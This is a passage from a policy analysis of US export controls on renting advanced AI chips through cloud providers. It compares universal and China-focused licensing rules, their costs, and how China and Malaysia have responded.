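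The license requirement does not depend on who will rent the chips. A Japanese company building a data center in Malaysia needs a license for its servers even if every tenant is Japanese. Once the servers are running, it needs no further license under this provision just to rent them to E, because the control covers a broad range of places and buyers but does not directly restrict renters.

A seller can send chips to a firm in the five countries without this license if the firm or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. An American cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia while a Malaysian competitor waits for a license. This could send customers in Southeast Asia toward American clouds, at least while local providers are short of chips, although companies often warn that export controls drive customers to foreign clouds.

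The exemption makes some sense as a security measure, since US prosecutors can easily pursue American parent companies. It also looks like industrial policy to the countries concerned. CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) describes the region's data center industry as booming, so the delays could be expensive. Singapore's government responded that the country was "a trusted international business hub, underpinned by a strong rule of law" (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*) and said it was reviewing the details with US authorities.

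BIS has also threatened to impose import restrictions and new license requirements on countries that tolerate evasion of the rule, and to lower their status in the export control system. A government that wants to avoid these penalties has a reason to investigate companies like F. The threat may curb resellers more than requiring a license for every foreign renter would, because local police can visit F's office.

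### What universal licensing would cost

BIS, a small agency, handled 37,943 license applications in fiscal year 2023, taking an average of 38 days and denying about 2 percent. In August 2025 Reuters reported that thousands of applications were stuck there. If a universal rule with no size threshold produced applications for 100,000 foreign cloud customers, far fewer than large cloud companies have, BIS would receive more than two and a half times its 2023 total on top of its existing work.

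With a threshold like the remote access rule's 12 million TPP, BIS might receive hundreds of applications instead of hundreds of thousands, because few firms outside the United States rent 758 or more H100s at once. Those applications would be complicated, though, and most would come from firms that nobody suspects of wrongdoing.

Congress has not budgeted for either outcome. The House bill authorizes no new funding, according to Chemical Facility Security News. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimate for the earlier House bill, *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act* (2024), put the cost at $8 million through 2029, subject to later appropriations. That might pay for writing rules and reviewing some licenses, but hardly for reviewing every foreign customer. A separate bill, H.R. 7003, would let BIS hire up to 25 technical experts at senior federal pay, according to CBO, which would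 help but would not provide enough staff to vet the world's cloud customers.

The cost to American companies could be much larger. About $120 billion of Microsoft's revenue in its 2024 fiscal year, roughly half the total, came from outside the United States, though that includes office software and games, not just cloud services. If a universal license requirement reduced those sales by 1 percent, Microsoft would lose $1.2 billion a year in revenue, 150 times the CBO estimate. This is only an illustration, since a rule limited to large blocks of AI chips would affect a small part of Microsoft's business.

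All cloud companies would also have to change how they deal with customers. *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, a client alert on Mondaq, warns of significant disruption because these companies built their compliance systems on the understanding that providing computing power is not an export.

Allied customers already worry about depending on American technology. The research firm Synergy estimates that Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold about 70 percent of the European cloud market. In 2025 the International Criminal Court, whose prosecutor was under US sanctions, decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source product. This suggests that some institutions will accept the trouble of switching to reduce the risk of losing a service for political reasons, although the court's decision did not involve AI chips.

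Switching to a European provider would not be enough for a customer to escape a universal rule on AI computing. The provider's Nvidia chips would still be subject to US jurisdiction, so the rule could still apply. The customer would need chips designed and made without controlled American technology, which Huawei would be willing to supply.

The rule's backers could defend this burden by pointing to the amount of computing power involved. IAPS cites reports that China could be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would raise its total access to advanced AI computing power by about 60 percent. That amount justifies a considerable burden, but a headquarters test with a size threshold already covers most of the firms likely to be renting on that scale. The broad rule's only extra benefit is that it would catch firms that could deceive a provider but not BIS.

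### Renters E and G

A universal rule would cover E, the French AI firm with no Chinese owners. E would need permission to rent from an American provider, a Japanese one or even a French one. At BIS's 2023 average, E would wait 38 days for a decision, more than a third of the length of its three-month training run. BIS would almost certainly approve the application, and a provider could have found everything BIS learned in the French company register and E's shareholder records.

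If the rule used the EAR's definition of a foreign person, it would not cover G, the Delaware company that A owns outright. A's engineers in Shanghai are foreign persons, so they would still need permission to log in through G's account. But the provider would have to notice them, and G could avoid the requirement by hiring engineers in Delaware to run the work and email the results to Shanghai. Renting the chips would not need a license, though sending the finished model abroad might, depending on the model and its use.

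| Rule | E | G |
|---|---|---|
| Universal rule on foreign persons | Covers it | Does not cover G itself, but covers A's engineers abroad |
| House bill | Lets BIS cover it | Lets BIS cover A's engineers abroad, but not G itself |
| Senate bill | Does not cover it | Lets BIS cover G's access from outside the United States |
| Remote access rule now in force | Does not cover it | Covers it at foreign data centers |

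The exemption from the five-country licenses has a similar weakness. As BIS summarizes it, a firm qualifies if it *or* its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. If G had a real head office in Delaware, it would seem to qualify despite its parent in Shanghai. G would still need a license to receive chips in Malaysia, because the older headquarters test requires one for any firm whose ultimate parent is in China.

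Congress could close the gap by covering American companies with foreign parents. The rule would then apply to T-Mobile US, which is majority-owned by Deutsche Telekom, and to the American subsidiaries of Toyota and Siemens. Covering only companies with parents in China would include G and exclude the others, but the rule would no longer be universal.

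## Covering only Chinese renters

In November 2026 BIS chose to apply the headquarters test to large rentals in its remote access rule instead of covering every foreign renter. This leaves E, the French AI firm, free to rent.

The case for a rule this narrow rests on four claims:

1. The security threat that justifies a limit on renting comes from China.
2. Customers in allied countries can go on renting without asking permission.
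3. BIS has far fewer applications to review than it would under a universal rule.
4. The rule matches the limits on buying chips, so a firm that cannot buy them cannot rent them either.

If all four are true, covering everyone else adds a lot of cost and very little security.

BIS fears that advanced AI could help with weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage, algorithmic theft and disinformation. Governments other than China's might also want such help, and the rule covers other countries too. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026), an Associated Press story, also names Russia, Iran and Cuba among the countries covered. "Only Chinese renters" is therefore shorthand for all of Country Group D:5 plus Macau. The shorthand is fair because the firms that journalists have found renting thousands of chips are Chinese.

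Allied customers are mostly unburdened. E needs no license, though its provider has to ask about Chinese owners. Some countries that are not US adversaries face more limits because the BIS rule restricts destinations as well as renters. It requires new licenses for shipments to Malaysia and four other countries. According to Morrison Foerster, it also restores older license requirements for Country Groups D:1 and D:4, which the EAR define by national security and missile concerns.

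A rough calculation suggests that BIS could handle the license applications. If China rents the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, as reports cited by IAPS suggest, at most 883 rentals would need a license, because the smallest rental that needs one is 758 chips. BIS handled almost 38,000 applications of all kinds in 2023. One rental might need several licenses if the chips arrive in several shipments, but the total would still be manageable.

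The claim that the rule matches the limits on sales is the weakest of the four, because BIS loosened some of those limits in January 2026.

### Four meanings of "Chinese"

A firm can count as Chinese because of where its staff work, where its head office is, who owns it or which passports its owners hold. The choice of test matters most for firms that meet only one of them.

| Renter | User is in China | Headquarters or ultimate parent in China | Investors in China own at least half | Chinese firms and citizens anywhere own at least half |
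|---|---|---|---|---|
| B, the Singapore firm that A controls | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ByteDance's Singapore subsidiary | No | Yes | Probably not | Probably not |
| A German carmaker's Shanghai subsidiary | Yes | Doubtful | No | No |
| D, whose founders moved to Singapore | No | No, if they run it from there | No | Yes |

A location test is the easiest to apply automatically, since a provider can see where a connection comes from, but it is also the easiest to evade. A user in Shenzhen can appear to be in Sydney by using a virtual private network (VPN), and a Chinese company can send a few engineers to Singapore to run its training from there. The test also counts the German carmaker's engineers in Shanghai as Chinese users but does not cover B.

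A citizenship test has the opposite fault, because it would cover people who have left China and may have no wish to help its government. It would also require providers to check the citizenship of their customers' shareholders. BIS based its rule on headquarters, which seems the best of the four tests for finding the firms that build large AI models, though it depends on terms that BIS has not defined.

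### The 2023 proposal to restrict users in China

An early version of the narrow rule was based on the user's location. According to CNAS's *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), researchers at CSET and CNAS set out two options for restricting cloud access in May 2023. One was the control on military and security users. The other would have stopped providers from giving any user located in China, Hong Kong or Macau access to the advanced chips that BIS had restricted in October 2022.

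The CSET researchers assumed that the government would worry about every user in China, including commercial ones, because China's policy of military-civil fusion made it likely that advanced technology would reach the army. They then considered which data centers the control could cover. Data centers in China could already use only chips bought before October 2022 or smuggled chips. The big American cloud companies serve China through local "operating partners", which made it hard to tell whether US law applied to their sales there.

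For data centers elsewhere, the only available EAR control was the one on support by US persons, which foreign providers could avoid by not involving any. CSET also argued that even with perfect identity checks, Chinese firms could buy or rent larger numbers of weaker chips that BIS did not restrict, and perhaps reach similar total performance.

The researchers advised against the control, but they thought renting abroad might become common if export controls widened the gap between the chips available in China and elsewhere, even though Chinese data rules encouraged companies to train their models at home.

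CSET took the same position in its comment on BIS's October 2023 chip rule. It added that BIS had just dealt with the most worrying case, the data centers that Chinese cloud companies ran outside China, by applying the headquarters test to chip purchases. CSET called the remaining problem "likely minimal" and said addressing it was not worth losing customers, speeding up Chinese self-sufficiency and reducing visibility.

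### How much Chinese firms rent

The problem no longer looks minimal. IAPS reports that China rents computing capacity equivalent to 670,000 H100s, which raises its total by about 60 percent. That would mean China has about 1.1 million H100s' worth of its own and rents more than a third of the capacity it uses.

This estimate rests on press reports and could be far off, but other evidence supports it. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Tan (2026) writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. At least 11 Chinese entities with links to the state have sought restricted American technology through clouds in other countries. Much of the computing power now under construction in Southeast Asia will serve Chinese customers who have reserved it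 for five to seven years.

The US government seems to have been slow to measure any of this. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that in August 2026 a US agency was mapping how Chinese AI firms legally rented chips overseas. Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing lab Moonshot AI, prompted the interest.

Tan argues that the 2,300 Blackwell chips in Jakarta used by INF Tech, a Chinese start-up little known outside the industry, were enough to fine-tune (adapt) a leading model but "orders of magnitude" too few to train a new one. That may be true of the largest models. But those chips have about as much computing power as 5,200 H100s, if they perform like Nvidia's B200. DeepSeek's V3 model was among the world's best in late 2024, and its training took 2.8 million chip-hours. At similar efficiency, INF Tech could have repeated that training in a little over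 three weeks.

The newer figures do not show that CSET's judgment was wrong at the time, because it was about American providers and a small performance gap. Most of the known renting goes through Asian operators. Tan thinks Chinese firms probably rent inside the United States too, but finds much less information about it. CSET's forecast has proved more accurate than its estimate of demand, because the gap grew and Chinese firms went abroad.

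### Whether customers would switch suppliers

CSET expected that a ban would send Chinese customers to foreign clouds. That made sense for a control on Americans, because a French or Japanese provider could ignore it. The November rule applies to chips, so a Japanese provider with Nvidia hardware needs the same license as an American provider with a data center in Japan.

The rule may even push customers toward US data centers, since C, the Beijing lab, could replace a cluster in Johor with an unrestricted one in Virginia. Tan warned in May 2026 that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage this, and argued for restricting US ones at the same time.

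Chinese chips are the other possible substitute. Some analysts fear that data center operators in Southeast Asia will tire of American paperwork and buy from Huawei instead. The region's market for data center space is growing fast, and a country that builds on Chinese hardware might also adopt Chinese technical standards. But Tan reports a "severe near-term shortage" of Chinese AI chips for export, so the threat to switch is probably not very credible for the next year or two. It becomes more credible as Chinese production grows, which matters because large data centers take years to plan.

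A limit on renting gives China another reason to make its own chips, as CSET said, but China already has several. Tan notes that Beijing has been requiring its technology companies to use more homegrown chips and was reportedly considering its own restrictions on imports. Beijing was doing this while renting abroad was still legal, so the November rule may speed up the policy but could hardly have started it.

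### What the US government can see

A US intelligence agency might prefer a Chinese lab to rent American computers because the agency could then monitor the lab. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what their customers run, but they are technically able to.

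Tan suggests that Chinese labs rent in third countries mostly because Washington has less legal and practical ability to collect intelligence there. If so, the United States was already losing much of its visibility into what they rent before any BIS restriction on cloud use. A lab that rents from an Indonesian operator through a local reseller leaves few records with an American company.

Licensing recovers some of the information, since an application should show who the customer is and how much it wants to rent. If the rule drives some Chinese labs into American data centers, intelligence agencies will also see more of them. That could be a reason to leave the gap open, but BIS has not given it as one. Keeping the gap open for this purpose also means accepting that the labs will finish their models in those data centers. If a model is dangerous, useful intelligence on its training run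 is a poor substitute for preventing the run.

### Renting a chip that BIS will let a firm buy

In December 2025, President Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and a similar AMD chip to China in return for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to Pillsbury. BIS carried this out in January 2026 with a rule that gives case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 qualifies for this review, but the newer B200 does not.

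Besides meeting the conditions on remote users, the exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their orders and that its total shipments of the chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from every shipment.

These changes leave C with very different prospects depending on how it gets the chips. Suppose it wants to use 1,000 of them.

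| How C gets the use of 1,000 chips | H200 | B200 |
|---|---|---|
| A seller ships them from the United States to Beijing | License, case by case if the seller meets the conditions | License, presumption of denial |
| A seller ships them to Beijing from a third country | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
| A seller ships them to C's own data center in Japan | License, presumption of denial | License, presumption of denial |
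| C rents them from a Japanese company in Japan | License, case by case | License, case by case |
| C rents them in Virginia | No license under these rules | No license under these rules |

BIS can consistently require a license to rent a chip that it also licenses for sale. The requirement still allows rentals that BIS approves, and on paper BIS reviews H200 rentals and direct H200 sales in the same way. Sales are also subject to a volume cap, laboratory tests and a fee. If C could rent any number of H200s in Johor without a license, those conditions would restrict only firms that chose to buy their chips.

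Other parts of the table are harder to defend. C has a better chance of getting H200s in Beijing than in its own building in Japan, even though American officials can't easily inspect the chips in Beijing and probably can in Japan. The volume cap may explain this, because it counts only shipments to China and Macau. BIS could have made it count chips shipped to Chinese firms elsewhere too.

In the B200 column, BIS presumes it will deny a license to sell C the chip but reviews rentals to C case by case. That makes sense only if a rented chip is less dangerous than a sold one. If BIS believes this, it should say so and explain which rentals it will approve. Otherwise, it should apply a presumption of denial to B200 rentals and keep case-by-case review for the H200 class.

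### The argument for renting instead of selling

Some people think that a rented chip is safer, because a government can order a provider to end the rental. Chinese customers also keep paying companies that depend on American hardware, and data centers in other countries keep buying that hardware.

Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI*, defends the arrangement along roughly these lines. Responding to a *Wall Street Journal* article about Malaysian data centers that had become a key source of computing power for China's leading AI companies, Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and for good reasons.

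Tan describes a more strategic version, in which the United States lets Chinese firms rent from foreign clouds, and become dependent on them, until the danger is serious enough to justify cutting off access. A cutoff could quickly reduce China's AI capacity in a crisis, but an administration "can pull this lever only once", because Chinese firms would then stop relying on foreign clouds and the threat would no longer work.

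A renter keeps the models it has already trained, so the disadvantage of waiting to restrict access grows with every finished training run. BIS can restrict access more than once. It can approve most applications this year, refuse them next year and relax again after a trade deal. But it could surprise renters only once, and it gave up that chance when it announced the rule in November.

Long contracts make the power to end rentals quickly less useful. An operator that has borrowed money to build a site for one Chinese tenant will lobby hard against a cutoff, and so will its government. A cutoff could also bankrupt companies in friendly countries.

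### The argument against both

Many in Congress oppose letting Chinese firms use the best American chips in any form. Tan reports that Representative Mike Lawler, who sponsored RASA, has called cloud rentals the "weakest link" in export controls. Some senators also want tighter controls on sales. ABC News reports that Senate bills would let Congress review licenses for selling advanced AI chips to China and have Commerce track chips to prevent diversion.

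They reason that a model does not depend on who owned the hardware that trained it. Physical possession of the chips matters for some military purposes, such as weapons that must work without a network connection. But Tan accepts that rented chips are more than sufficient for training leading models or analyzing intelligence. The argument also has a commercial version, which is that Chinese labs training on American chips can compete with OpenAI and Anthropic sooner and perhaps more cheaply, undercutting the companies that paid to develop the technology first.

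People who hold this view would see the January and November rules as conflicting, but the two make more sense together as a bargaining strategy. If Chinese firms cannot rent advanced chips freely, a license to buy H200s is worth more to them, and the United States can ask for more in return. Tan makes this argument and adds that RASA could provide leverage even if BIS never used its new powers. However, Beijing's response to the offer of H200s was lukewarm even before the November rule, so the extra leverage may be modest.

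### Beijing's response and the risk of retaliation

China objected the day after BIS released the rule. Its Commerce Ministry said it would take countermeasures if the United States "insist[ed] on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The Foreign Ministry called the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for American law applied abroad, in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Both outlets belong to the Chinese state and are reliable sources for its position, but not for much else.

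China has followed through on such threats before. It responded to the Affiliates Rule, which BIS adopted in 2025, and to high American tariffs by imposing sweeping controls on exports of rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. China makes 93 percent of the world's magnets, according to Tan, and American weapons makers need them. The two governments then suspended the rule and the export controls.

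*China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the warning came days before a summit between Xi Jinping and Trump. Trump sounded cautious when asked about a dispute between his Treasury and Commerce departments over restricting Megaspeed. He suggested that Commerce might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

Early signs did not point to a repeat of 2025. Later in November, China extended its suspension of limits on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States, but only until late January. Beijing may be waiting to see how many licenses BIS refuses. Unlike a flat ban, a rule with case-by-case review gives both governments something to negotiate over.

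A universal rule probably would not have annoyed Beijing much less. Both ministries complained that the United States was interfering in trade between China and other countries, and a rule on all foreign renters would interfere in more of that trade.

### Malaysia's response

The narrow rule does not apply to most foreign customers, but it affects the countries where Chinese firms rent. Malaysia approved RM123.5 billion (about US$30 billion) of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026, more than a third of all approved investment (Mustaffa, 2026, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*).

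Malaysia's government has mostly chosen to cooperate. Two days after the rule's release, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said that data centers should comply, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). He also wanted the United States to clarify how the licenses would work and what the rule meant for services to third parties. He said Malaysia had received no evidence that its data center tenants were illegally re-exporting chips. AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Malaysia had been considering its own law to monitor data centers and their use of advanced chips before the rule.

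After BIS put Megaspeed and six related companies on the Entity List, Malaysia's trade ministry had an agency tell data center operators not to host the seven companies, lease them space or provide them with services. This went further than American law, because the United States has never used the Entity List to restrict services based only on whether a customer is named on it.

Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim set a limit on this cooperation when he spoke to parliament on December 1. According to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026), he said that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not agree to stop Chinese or other foreign companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His remarks, which were mainly about factories, suggest that Malaysia will resist anything that looks like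 a general exclusion of Chinese business, but they leave open whether it would help enforce a limit on Chinese renters.

Investors reacted faster than governments. A property consultant in Johor told Mustaffa that investors had become more selective and that projects with mostly Chinese customers might struggle to get funding. A Shanghai-based source who had managed a Malaysian project said that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". According to the source, some operators had reserved electricity far in advance and set aside half of it for Chinese clients.

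That is one anonymous person's estimate, and people in the industry also told Mustaffa that the effect would be uneven. Data centers that serve online shops and social media are at less risk, partly because the rule exempts recommender systems. Still, the estimate fits the other evidence that Chinese customers account for a large part of the region's demand. It also shows that under a narrow rule, a Malaysian landlord with a half-built data center may lose a great deal even though E loses nothing.

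### Options in between

BIS or Congress could restrict fewer Chinese firms than the November rule does. The narrowest option would cover only listed firms and their majority-owned subsidiaries. It would do little about the 670,000 H100s, since large renters such as Alibaba could keep renting.

Another choice is to cover all Chinese firms but only for very large rentals. The November rule already has a threshold of 758 H100s, so the question is whether that is the right level. Tan suggests that BIS could review only applications for clusters big enough to train frontier models. This would spare ordinary businesses and leave BIS with perhaps a few dozen cases. But if BIS set the threshold at 20,000 H100s, a lab renting just under that number could repeat DeepSeek V3's training in about six days. Labs could also split their work among several providers, as they can now, but each piece could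 be much larger.

A government could instead identify everyone who rents a large block of chips and restrict only a few of them. Providers would report the customer, its parent and the amount of computing power, and BIS would intervene when it had a specific reason. E would fill out a form but would not wait for a license, and F, the Malaysian reseller, would have to name C. The United States would also still be able to observe Chinese AI development and could tighten the rules later.

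An identification duty would be most useful where the November rule does not apply. American data centers have no general duty to identify their foreign customers, so nobody in government can say how much C already rents in Virginia. The identification duty would cost much less than a license requirement, but every Chinese lab on the register could keep training until BIS acted on what it learned.

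Tan combines parts of these options. Providers would apply strict identity checks to listed firms and their affiliates, and any renter above a set amount of computing power would face an audit. The audit would catch an unlisted lab that the identity checks missed, but it would only show who the customer is and what it is doing. C is an unlisted commercial lab that openly trains a general-purpose model, so an audit would reveal nothing new about it. BIS would still have to decide whether to refuse C just because it is a Beijing company.
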